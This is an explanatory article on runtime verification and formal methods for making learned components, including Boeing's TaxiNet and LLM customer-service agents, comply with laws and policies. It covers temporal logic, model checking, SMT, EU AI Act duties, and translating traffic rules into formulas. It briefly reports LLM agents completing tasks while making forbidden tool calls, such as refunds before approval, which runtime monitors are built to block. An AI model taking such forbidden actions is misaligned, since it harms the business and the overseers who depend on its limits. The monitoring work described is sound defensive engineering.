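# Runtime verification of machine-learning systems for regulatory compliance

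## What is checked, when, and with which techniques

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A separate program reads a record of what the system does and compares it with a precise statement of what the system should do. The technique belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to establish what a program can and cannot do, and early users at NASA applied it to spacecraft and aircraft software. Engineers now also apply it to learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as neural networks, decision trees, or language-model agents (language models that act by calling tools such as a booking system). Laws, technical standards and company policies limit what these components may do. Runtime verification alone is seldom enough to show that they stay within those limits, so engineers combine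 it with model checking, SMT solving, property-based testing and runtime contracts.

Boeing has been developing an experimental system in which a neural network called TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images, and a controller uses the estimates to steer. The aircraft must never leave the taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) translates this requirement into a limit of 8 metres on either side of the centre line.

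The other system is a language-model agent that answers a shop's customers and can call a payment tool. It may issue a refund only after a staff member has approved that refund.

### Why code review and test scores fall short

A reviewer can check whether a conventional program could pay a refund too early by finding the line that calls the payment tool and the condition that controls when it runs. A neural network has no such line, because its code describes multiplications and additions. Its output depends on numerical parameters set during training, none of which corresponds to a rule. Perception networks have thousands or millions of these parameters, and large language models can have hundreds of billions. The company that deploys a language model often cannot inspect the parameters, because it buys black-box access and sees only the inputs and outputs.

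Most agent developers write the policy into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into automatic checks, is motivated by how this tends to fail: the agent finishes the customer's task but breaks the policy in the process, and the tool carries out the forbidden call without an error message.

Developers usually measure a learned component by its score on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that accuracy and similar scores measure performance empirically and guarantee nothing. A score is an average, so a high one does not show that the component always obeys a rule such as "never leave the taxiway". Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's position correctly in 99% of 10,000 test images. If the hundred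 errors are scattered, the controller probably corrects each one at the next image. If they all come from one stretch of wet tarmac, they could steer the aircraft onto the grass. The score is the same in both cases, and it covers only the test images, while in operation the network will also meet other light, other weather and camera faults.

For agents, the gap between benchmark scores and rule compliance can be even wider, because a benchmark that inspects only the final result may miss a forbidden intermediate step. However, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks on each proposed action can also raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because an unnoticed violation sometimes corrupts records that the rest of the task depends on.

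### Properties, safety and liveness

Engineers check a rule against a trace, which is the recorded sequence of events or states in one run of a system, such as "request received, order looked up, approval recorded, refund issued". A property is a precise statement about behaviour that is true or false of a system or of one run, and a specification is the set of properties a system must have.

The standard mathematical account comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that stops simply repeats its last state for ever, and a property P as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce lies in P. Within this framework they separate two kinds of property:

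- In a safety property, something bad never happens. If a run lies outside P, then some finite beginning of that run already settles the matter, and no continuation can bring it back into P.
- In a liveness property, something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning α, however unpromising, has some continuation β such that the whole run αβ lies in P.

"No refund before approval" is a safety property, because a later approval does not undo the breach. "Every refund request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because a customer who has waited a year could still get an answer. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement a rule-maker could state about single runs can be split into these two parts.

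The distinction matters to anyone who drafts or audits rules because no log can prove a breach of a duty that has no deadline while the system is still running. Adding a deadline makes the duty a safety property. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) does this for traffic law. Its version of one rule requires a car to move off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. A counter starts at that moment, and the rule is broken if the counter runs out before the car moves.

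### Writing rules about order and time

Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. The most common variety, linear temporal logic, adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) recommends it for stating what AI products must do, and illustrates it with rules about red lights, invoices and shipping like those in the table.

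| Operator | Meaning at a given step | Everyday rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (□) | the condition holds now and at every later step | Always stop at red lights. | □(red light → stop) |
| eventually (◇) | the condition holds now or at some later step | Whoever receives a valid invoice eventually pays it. | □(invoice → ◇ payment) |
| next (○) | the condition holds at the following step | When a card goes in, the cash machine asks for the PIN next. | □(card in → ○ PIN request) |
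| until (U) | one condition holds at every step before another comes true, and the other does come true | Do not ship the goods until the payment arrives. | (¬ship) U payment |

"Next" and "until" are the basic operators, and "eventually" and "always" are defined from them. "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never holds.

In its standard meaning, "until" also requires the awaited event to happen, so the shipping formula is false of a run in which the customer never pays, even if the goods stay in the warehouse. But an agent that never receives an approval and never issues a refund complies with the refund rule. The correct formula is therefore ((¬refund) U approval) ∨ □¬refund, which also allows runs with no refund.

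Even this version works for only one refund. When there are many orders, approval for one must not permit a refund for another, but a single fact called "approval" doesn't record which order was approved. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore uses a richer logic that can express "for every object, an irreversible action on it requires an earlier approval for it".

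The formulas refer to facts that are true or false at each step, but a language model produces text, so a labelling function turns raw data, such as text or images, into those facts. This is easy for "refund issued", because the payment tool leaves a record. Alamdari and colleagues also give the example that the agent should greet the customer warmly. The labelling function for that is likely to be a second language model, and its mistakes carry over into the verdict.

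### All behaviours or one run

Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, one can ask whether every run the system could produce belongs to the property, or whether a particular recorded run does.

An answer about every run is much stronger, but it requires a description of everything the system can do. If the answer is no, the checker usually supplies a counterexample, a concrete input or run that breaks the property, which an engineer can replay and study. If the answer is yes, its reliability depends on whether the checker is sound, meaning that its positive verdicts are never wrong, given its stated assumptions. A checker is complete if it reaches a verdict on every question of its kind, given enough time. A sound checker may still raise false alarms or return "unknown". Developers often accept this in exchange for speed, and Dolcetti and colleagues note that complete methods for neural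 networks scale poorly.

When a component is too complex to analyse directly, engineers replace it with a simpler model, called an abstraction. Some abstractions allow everything the real component can do, as well as behaviour it never shows. A proof about such a model also holds for the component, but a counterexample may describe something the component never does. Other abstractions are based on measurements. For the taxiway system, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network mistakes one position for another, so their conclusions hold only as far as the test images represent the images the camera captures in operation.

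Checking one run is far easier than verifying the whole system. It requires only the trace and the property, not a model of the system, so it works on a black box. The verdict applies to the real system in its real environment, but it covers only the observed run. Liveness properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", show the difference. In a finite-state model, a checker can refute this property by finding a loop in which the answer never comes. A runtime monitor has only the finite beginning of a run, so it must keep waiting because the answer could still come. The survey *SoK* (2026) judges that proof about a whole system is currently impractical if the system contains a large language model, and treats runtime verification as a complement to such proof, not a substitute.

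### The techniques

Researchers built model checking and SMT solving for use before release. Both now also serve at run time.

**Model checking** checks whether a model of the system, made up of states and the possible steps between them, satisfies a property, usually written in temporal logic. The model checker explores every state the model can reach and returns either a confirmation or a counterexample. If the steps carry probabilities, it returns the probability that the property holds. Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, proposed the method in the 1980s, according to the history in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015). It has long been used for hardware and software, but Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues observe in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) that in practice it can handle only a high-level abstraction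 of an adaptive system or a fairly simple part of one. Wang and Wei's ProbGuard uses model checking at run time. It builds a small probabilistic model from recorded runs, and during operation a model checker computes how likely the agent is to stay safe from its present state. ProbGuard intervenes if that probability drops below a threshold. The delay was under 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 for a driving system.

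**SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving** takes a logical formula with arithmetic in it and searches for values that make the formula true, or proves that none exist. To verify a network, an engineer writes the network and the permitted inputs as constraints and adds the negation of the desired property. Any solution is then a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds for all of those inputs. The main obstacle is size. The networks in the field's annual competition have at most a few million parameters. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses the solver at runtime to check each tool call that a customer-service agent plans. Here a solution means that the call can be reconciled with the policy, and the system blocks the call if there is none. In tests on airline bookings, invalid calls fell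 from roughly half to 29% of all calls that change records, though the agent also made fewer correct ones. The solver's logic is exact, but a language model extracts the facts it uses and can get them wrong.

**Property-based testing** runs a program on inputs from a generator and checks each time that a stated property holds. The tester need not know the correct output in advance. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) gives the example of a sorting function, where each element of the output must be no greater than the next. QuickCheck, the tool that made the method popular, tries 100 random inputs by default, according to *QuickerCheck* (2024). When an input fails, the tool "shrinks" it by searching for a smaller input that still fails. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a failing data structure of 31 nodes, only one of which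 was needed to trigger the fault. The method normally runs before release. A failure proves that the program violates the property, but a pass covers only the inputs the tool generated.

**Runtime contracts** go back to Bertrand Meyer's programming language Eiffel. A contract sets conditions on what a component receives (the assumption) and on what it does (the guarantee). During operation, the contract checks each input and each proposed output or action and returns a verdict. The system can act on the verdict at once, for instance by blocking a refund call that has no recorded approval. The checks in *NOMOS* accept facts only from tool results and from what the user wrote, never from the model's own statements, and reach a decision within microseconds.

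**Monitoring** checks a trace against a property as the trace grows, reporting after each event whether the run has violated the property, has satisfied it or is still undecided. A monitor stores what it needs from earlier events, so it suits rules about order better than a contract, which in its simplest form checks a single exchange. The same program can also check stored logs after the run, as an auditor would.

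### The order of the work

The first step is to state the rule as a property. Every later verdict is about that property, so an error in it affects them all. Before release, engineers prove what they can and test the rest. They also use these results to decide what to monitor. For example, the analysis by Păsăreanu and colleagues assumes that the images in operation follow the same distribution as the test images, an assumption that needs monitoring the whole time the aircraft is taxiing. Weyns and colleagues suggest a similar division, with model checking to establish a safe envelope before release and a runtime check to test whether the next change of state would leave it.

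For some agents, verification before execution and enforcement during it both happen within a single task. In *Soteria* (2026), a language model drafts a plan, and an automated verifier checks every possible trace of that plan against the policy before the agent takes its first step. Enforcement continues while the plan runs. The proof is much easier to obtain than one covering all behaviours of the agent because it covers only those of one plan.

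Monitoring is of little use unless the system responds to violations, whether by blocking an action, requesting a new plan, handing control to a person or stopping the aircraft. The last step is reporting, for which Weyns and colleagues ask for evidence that people can read and audit. They also say that a model checker that produces evidence during operation needs certification for that use. If the developers retrain the component, the proofs and tests from before release no longer apply to it, so checking starts again from that stage.

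## Turning a legal requirement into a property that can be checked

Laws and company policies address people, who can fill gaps with common sense and argue about the meaning afterwards. A monitor or a model checker needs a property that is true or false of every trace. Getting from one to the other takes roughly six steps:

1. Choose one obligation and collect the texts that define it, including court decisions.
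2. Split it into parts that someone could measure, and restate each part in plain language.
3. Name the observable facts on which each part depends.
4. Write the formula.
5. Test the formula on example traces, some lawful and some unlawful.
6. Have a person who knows the law confirm that the formula means what the law means.

The first four steps follow *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, which formalizes German motorway law. The paper also involves lawyers at the second step, while the rule is still in ordinary language.

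Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, split the work into codification and concretisation, a division that later projects have kept. Codification produces the logical structure of the rule, such as "if one vehicle follows another, it keeps a safe distance". Concretisation then defines each term using positions, speeds and accelerations. A lawyer can check the logical structure, but defining "safe distance" also requires some physics and a choice of numbers.

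### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU AI Act places its most extensive duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI safety component in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside both annexes, so its rules come from company policy and consumer law. The taxiway system falls under aviation law, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules under that law for AI safety components.

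Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 are therefore not yet binding. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

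Article 72, on monitoring after sale, is in a chapter that was not expressly postponed, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it has little to apply to, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply must comply with them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

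The articles differ in how much of them an engineer can check automatically.

| Article | Duty | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Test before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | A threshold, which the provider chooses |
| 12, logging | Record events automatically over the system's lifetime | A formula, once someone has listed the events |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, supervise and override the system | Formulas for approval and override, but neither a formula nor a threshold for understanding |
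| 15, accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and withstand faults and attacks | Thresholds, several for each word |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Collect and review experience from use, under a written plan | Neither, until the plan sets dates and limits |

#### Duties that yield a formula

The clearest case is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on street cameras. Article 14(5) forbids the operator to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The formula has the same form as the one for the refund rule. For every match m, it is ((¬act(m)) U confirmed(m)) ∨ □¬act(m), where confirmed(m) becomes true when the second person verifies the match. The formula needs an extra condition for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under other legislation.

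The third step is to name the observable facts, and the legally required logs do not cover all of them here. Article 12(3) requires the logs of these systems to record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. It does not require the time of each verification or the action that the operator took afterwards. A provider could keep every required record and still be unable to show that verification came before action, so the developer has to add those two events to the log.

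For other high-risk systems, the Act lets the provider choose which events to log. Article 12(2) requires only that the logs cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to the operator's own supervision. Once the provider has turned these categories into a list of events, the formula requires a log entry within a set time after each listed event.

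#### Duties that yield a threshold

The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". For example, a provider of an automatic taxiing system might set a limit on the probability of leaving the taxiway during one trip. No single trace can breach this limit because it applies across many runs. The check therefore has to be statistical or use a probabilistic model.

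The Act gives no numbers for Article 15 either. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) notes that terms such as "appropriate accuracy" and "sufficient robustness" need to be interpreted for each use and its risks. It divides robustness into resistance to attack, stability when the data change, and behaviour as performance degrades. Each needs its own test and therefore its own threshold.

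#### Duties that yield neither

No trace can show that a supervisor understands a system's limitations, so for such duties assessors rely on documents, training records and interviews. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, which are safeguards in governance, documentation and procedure, from tests, which measure how the system behaves. All seven methods they list for human oversight (Article 14) are controls, while five of the seven for robustness (Article 15) are tests, including fault injection and checks for data drift. Automated checking therefore contributes much more to Article 15 than to Article 14, even though the biometric rule under Article 14 is one of the easiest to formalise.

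The definition quoted in the aai-institute's *Record keeping* describes the monitoring system in Article 72 as activities to "collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems". The definition sets no deadline, so a log can prove a breach only if the provider's plan adds one, such as a promise to review every incident within 30 days.

One product can face several sets of rules. *Runtime verification and AI* (Colombo, Pace and Seychell, 2025) examines an AI-assisted litter detector for rural Malta, whose risks include poor data, incorrect function, physical safety and legal exposure. The paper proposes a runtime-verification architecture that accounts for both EU legislation and Maltese technology guidelines. It helps to record the source text beside each property, so that engineers can quickly find the affected formulas when the law is amended.

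### One traffic rule, from statute to formula

Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation generally requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if it brakes suddenly. It also forbids the driver ahead to brake hard without a compelling reason. Maierhofer and colleagues treat these as two rules. They explain that traffic law is usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. A self-driving car records its surroundings, so engineers can apply a more exact rule to the car.

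In plain language, the formalised rule requires the car to stay far enough back to avoid hitting any vehicle ahead in its lane, even if one or more of them stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car must restore the safe distance within a fixed time, t_c, from the start of the cut-in. Section 4(1) does not mention cutting in, but its words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, and the formalisation allows only this one.

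**Observable facts.** The formula needs four:

- *same_lane*: the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common.
- *in_front*: the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the car's front bumper.
- *cut_in*: the other vehicle straddles two or more lanes, including one of the car's, and is heading towards the car's path.
- *safe_distance*: the gap is larger than a computed minimum.

**Formula.** The researchers use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the temporal operators and, in their version, can also refer to the past:

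□( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬once[0, t_c](cut_in ∧ previously ¬cut_in) → safe_distance )

"Once[0, t_c] p" means p was true at some moment in the last t_c seconds, and "previously p" means p was true at the previous step. So "cut_in ∧ previously ¬cut_in" is true only at the step when a cut-in begins. For t_c seconds after that, the condition before the arrow is false, so the formula requires nothing of the car with respect to that vehicle. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) likewise divides each rule into a premise and a conclusion and puts the exceptions in the premise.

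**The numbers.** The minimum gap comes from the physics of braking:

d = v²/(2b) − v_a²/(2b_a) + v·t_d

Here v is the car's speed, b is its maximum deceleration, v_a and b_a are the same quantities for the vehicle ahead, and t_d is the car's reaction time. The formula takes the car's braking distance, subtracts that of the vehicle ahead, and adds the distance the car covers before it starts to brake.

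Section 4(1) gives none of the values this calculation needs. The researchers chose 10 m/s² for the car's braking, 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, 0.3 seconds for the reaction time and 3 seconds for t_c, and their paper labels these values "user-defined". If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the required gap is about 11 metres. If the car can brake at only 8 m/s², perhaps because the road is damp, the gap rises to about 22 metres. With the original braking values and a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, it is about 32 metres. Whoever chooses the values therefore decides much of what the rule requires.

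Other rules in the set needed similar choices.

| Vague expression | Value in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| brake abruptly | slow down by more than 2 m/s², or by that much more than the vehicle ahead |
| drive so slowly as to impede traffic | at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the speed the car could properly drive |
| congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| only slightly faster than the lane to the left | less than 20 km/h faster |

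A court might well choose different values. A manufacturer that adopts such a rule set should therefore record who approved each value and why, because the formula alone does not show that anyone with legal authority agreed to it.

### Testing the formula on examples

Hand-made traces are the cheapest test. For the distance rule, with both vehicles at 30 m/s and the values above, a lawyer and an engineer could agree on these verdicts before they run the checker:

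| Trace | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| The car follows at a steady 20 metres. | No violation |
| A vehicle cuts in, and two seconds later the gap is 8 metres. | No violation yet |
| Four seconds after the cut-in began, the gap is still 8 metres. | Violation |
| The car itself changes lane and ends up 8 metres behind another vehicle. | Violation at once |

The last case is there because someone might assume that the three-second allowance covers every lane change. It covers only cut-ins by other vehicles.

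Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas more broadly on the recorded movements of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. About 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits, and only 37% obeyed every rule in the evaluation. A low pass rate can mean that drivers break the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. For the distance rule, it is more likely that drivers break the law, because the required gap is short when calculated with very strong brakes and a 0.3-second reaction time.

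The perfect compliance scores for the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane are less informative, because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or blocked an emergency lane. They show that the formulas raised no false alarms in this traffic, but testing whether the formulas would detect a violation requires unlawful examples. The test of the rule on joining from an access ramp did include one, in a prepared scenario where one car breaks the rule and two obey it.

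Even a published formula can fail on a simple example. The paper defines "unnecessary braking" as an implication: if the car is slowing down, then certain conditions hold. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the printed definition counts a car at constant speed as braking unnecessarily. Nearly all normal driving would then breach the rule. The definition presumably should have used "and" instead, and the software evidently did not apply the printed version, since 95% of vehicles passed. Checking the formula against a single trace of a car cruising on an empty road would have revealed the error.

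### How often machine translation goes wrong

Few compliance teams have anyone who can write temporal logic, so a language model that translates rules into formulas is an attractive shortcut. Alamdari and colleagues expect most users to state their rules in ordinary language and leave the translation to software. Some rules need little work before they can be translated. One of their examples forbids an agent from processing a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation, which already specifies a numerical threshold and the facts to observe.

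The danger is that a formula can be grammatically correct but mean something different from the rule. For example, a model might translate the refund rule, "no refund before approval", as □(refund → ◇approval), which any checker will accept as input. But this formula requires only that an approval comes at the same time as each refund or at some point after it, so it permits the refunds before approval that the shop wanted to forbid. A model checker could then correctly prove that the agent satisfies the formula, but the proof would not show that the agent follows the refund rule.

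*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes this translation step as the bottleneck of the whole field. Its main figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate task descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The benchmark judges meaning by checking whether each translation is equivalent to a reference answer. Given no examples, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model fine-tuned for the task reached 34.2%.

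These percentages do not predict how a current model would handle a statute. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and has since been replaced by much stronger models, and PDDL describes planning problems, while a legal rule usually needs temporal logic. The gap of more than 60 percentage points between valid and correct outputs still matters, because a developer who tests only whether the checker accepts the formula sees the higher figure.

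Newer results are better but measure something different. Dantas and colleagues report that GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3% at deciding whether plans conform to their specifications. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that are real.) GPT-5 also generated the formal models for the checker, and nobody established whether those models had the right meaning. The review reports that leading models' translations into temporal logic are grammatically correct more than 90% of the time, but it found no study that kept errors in meaning below 10% across open-ended domains. It gives seven of its nine main conclusions the lowest grade of certainty, since most rest on one or two studies in narrow settings.

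Developers have tried several remedies. NL2LTL makes the model choose from a fixed set of rule templates, which limits the kinds of errors it can make. NL2Spec and ClarifySTL ask the user a question when a requirement is ambiguous. Another approach splits a long requirement into simpler parts and translates them separately. According to Dantas and colleagues, clarifying questions and splitting both reduce errors but don't eliminate them, so a person still has to check the result.

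### Reading the formula back

In back-translation, someone translates the finished formula back into ordinary language and compares it with the original rule. The faulty refund formula becomes "after every refund, or at the same moment, there is an approval". A shop manager who knows no logic can see that this is wrong.

The method works only if the back-translation depends on the formula alone. A language model that has seen the original rule may repeat it even if the formula contains errors. A separate model that receives only the formula is safer. A program that replaces each operator with a fixed phrase is safer still, though its output becomes hard to read when operators are nested, as in the traffic rule above.

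If two people or two models independently translate the same rule into linear temporal logic, software can determine whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, it can produce an example trace that satisfies one and violates the other. For the correct and the faulty refund formula, one such trace is "refund issued, approval recorded". The manager then only has to decide whether the shop should allow this sequence. If both translators made the same mistake, the comparison will not reveal it, so the final confirmation should check the formula against the legal text and not only against the other translation.

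### Rules that contradict each other

Each formula may be correct on its own and still conflict with another. Suppose a shop's policy contains two rules:

- The agent issues every refund within 24 hours of the request.
- The agent never issues a refund before a staff member approves it.

Suppose an agent must issue a refund within 24 hours of a request, but only after staff approve it. A solver that checks whether any run satisfies both rules will find one, because staff may approve in time or nobody may request a refund. The rules conflict only when a request arrives and staff do not approve it within 24 hours. The check should therefore treat requests and approvals as events outside the agent's control, and test whether the agent can comply whatever happens. In this case it cannot, because the approval may come too late. The shop could start the 24-hour clock at the approval, or impose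 a separate deadline on its staff.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes a similar check for traffic law. It turns each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and steps with clocks, and suggests running the automata in parallel to find rules that may conflict. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* criticises earlier formalisations, including that of the German motorway rules, for lacking this kind of verification.

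There are two common ways to settle a conflict between rules. One is to write an exception into a rule. The German rules forbid a car to brake abruptly without reason, but they also require it to restore a lost safe distance, which may take hard braking. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore exempt a car from the braking rule while it is too close to the vehicle ahead. The other way is to rank the rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes a project on the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, that sets priorities among conflicting rules. Ranking handles unforeseen conflicts better, but choosing the order is a legal judgement. A programmer who decides that keeping traffic moving outranks staying behind a solid line has interpreted the law, so a lawyer should review that decision.

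### Does a formula distort the concept?

"Safe distance" is fairly easy to formalise because it concerns physical quantities. Concepts such as fairness or meaningful human oversight are harder because their meaning is open to dispute and depends on the situation and on how people reached a decision. A formula fixes one interpretation, often an engineer's, and colleagues may then treat passing the check as proof that the system is fair or that human oversight is meaningful.

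The formula for human oversight of refunds requires an approval before each refund. A clerk who approves every request within a second, without reading it, satisfies the formula. The developer could require at least 20 seconds between request and approval, but the clerk could wait 20 seconds and still not read the request. Such conditions are easier to measure than the clerk's attention, but they don't guarantee it.

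Leaving a legal requirement vague also has drawbacks. Alamdari and colleagues cite a call for audits to use explicit, verifiable criteria instead of vague assessments of whether a system is "fair" or "safe", and warn that without clear standards even mandatory audits may produce superficial compliance. Someone has to interpret the concept in any case. Writing the interpretation down as a formula lets a regulator, a court or an affected customer read it and object to it, which they cannot do if it exists only in an assessor's head or in the parameters of a model.

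This is a good argument for writing criteria down, but a written criterion may still fail to capture the concept. Better recording helps with the shortage of evidence that Maierhofer and colleagues describe, but it does not remove every reason for vague law. Legislators also use broad words because they cannot foresee every situation.

Formulas for social concepts such as oversight are therefore safest when used as necessary conditions. A refund without an approval proves that oversight failed, but a clerk can also approve a refund without paying attention. The shop can claim that "a staff member approved every refund before payment". To claim that its oversight is effective, it needs other evidence, such as a sample of approvals that a second person has reviewed.

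## Model checking a system that contains a learned component

Besides a requirement written as a formula, a model checker needs a model of the system with a finite and fairly small number of states. Engineers can write such a model for the controller that steers Boeing's taxiing aircraft, and a rough one for the aircraft. The obstacle is the camera and the TaxiNet network. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the image size as 360 by 200 colour pixels. If each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits. The model would also need to specify which of these images the camera can produce at a given point on the taxiway, in rain, at dusk or with a dirty lens, and nobody has a mathematical description of that. Proofs about the network, which the next section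 covers, do not supply this description.

### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

The error table in the 2023 study by Păsăreanu and colleagues can replace the camera and the network because the controller sees only the network's estimate. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions into bands. The study uses five bands across the taxiway, each 3.2 metres wide, and three headings (left, straight and right). "Straight" covers everything within about 11.7 degrees of the taxiway's direction. A position more than 8 metres from the centre line, or a heading more than 35 degrees off, is an error state.
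2. Run test images with known true positions through the network and count its mistakes. The researchers had 11,108 images.
3. Join the resulting table to simple models of the controller and the aircraft.
4. Ask a probabilistic model checker, here a program called PRISM, for the probability of reaching an error state.

The counts for the heading were as follows.

| True heading | Classed as straight | Classed as left | Classed as right | Images |
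|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

The network correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 images taken when the aircraft was heading straight, so the model gives a correct estimate a probability of 0.675 in that case. The network's overall score for heading is 70%, but the model needs the separate entries because different mistakes have different effects. If the network classifies a straight heading as left, the controller turns the aircraft to the right, whereas if it classifies a right heading as straight, the controller may let the aircraft continue towards the edge.

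The joined model is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and not on how the system got there. If α(s, y) is the table's probability that true state s produces estimate y, then:

P(s, s′) = the sum of α(s, y) over every estimate y that makes the controller issue a command that takes the aircraft from s to s′

A companion paper, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, prints a smaller model with three position bands, which is easier to work through by hand. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre band and heading straight. Two kinds of estimate make the controller turn right:

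- "Centre band, heading left" has probability 0.962 × 0.304.
- "Left band", with a heading of straight or left, has probability 0.002 × 0.979.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 29.4%. This treats errors in position and heading as independent, a simplification that the main study also makes. The turn puts the aircraft in the right-hand band with its nose pointing right, and the next estimate determines whether the controller turns it back.

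PRISM receives the requirement as a query, P=? [F (cte = −1)]. F means "eventually", and cte is the cross-track error, the distance from the centre line. A value of −1 means "more than 8 metres". The checker adds up the probabilities of all runs that reach this state within a chosen number of steps. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

Păsăreanu and colleagues show their results as curves, for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight. Calculations from their published model give it about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within the first three moves and a 1.7% chance of turning more than 35 degrees. They consider a short horizon sufficient because the system only steers between waypoints set by a separate planning program. But a trip has many such stretches. If it had 20, each beginning on the centre line with a 0.9% risk, the aircraft would leave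 the taxiway on about one trip in six.

That would be unacceptable at a real airport, but the system was at an early stage, and Boeing cared more about trends than exact probabilities. The tables showed, for example, that the network handled left headings much better than right ones, perhaps because of where the camera sits. Boeing began retraining the network in response.

### The runtime guard and the problem of fog

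The study also tests a runtime guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The researchers searched the network's internal values for patterns that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One of the resulting rules combines eight conditions on the values of individual neurons. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another reading. After a set number of rejections in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. Unlike the error table, which requires only black-box access, the guard needs to read the network's internal values.

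The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 test images, or 82.1%. The researchers then rebuilt the error table from the accepted images alone and ran the analysis again. Over the same three moves, the probability of leaving the taxiway fell from about 0.9% to 0.4%, and the probability of turning too far fell from 1.7% to 0.8%. Both risks remain because the network is still wrong on some of the accepted images.

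The guard occasionally causes an unnecessary handover. It rejects 17.9% of images, so if the system hands over after three rejections in a row, the probability of a handover at any one estimate is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. Over 30 estimates, the probability of at least one handover is about 16%. Allowing five attempts instead of three reduces this to about 0.5%, but each extra attempt takes time while the aircraft is moving.

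These figures are valid only if rejections are independent, and in fog they are not. A second picture taken a moment later shows the same fog, so the guard will probably reject it too. In the extreme case, the guard rejects either every image on a stretch of taxiway or none of them. The probability of three rejections in a row is then 17.9%, the same as for one rejection and about thirty times the calculated figure.

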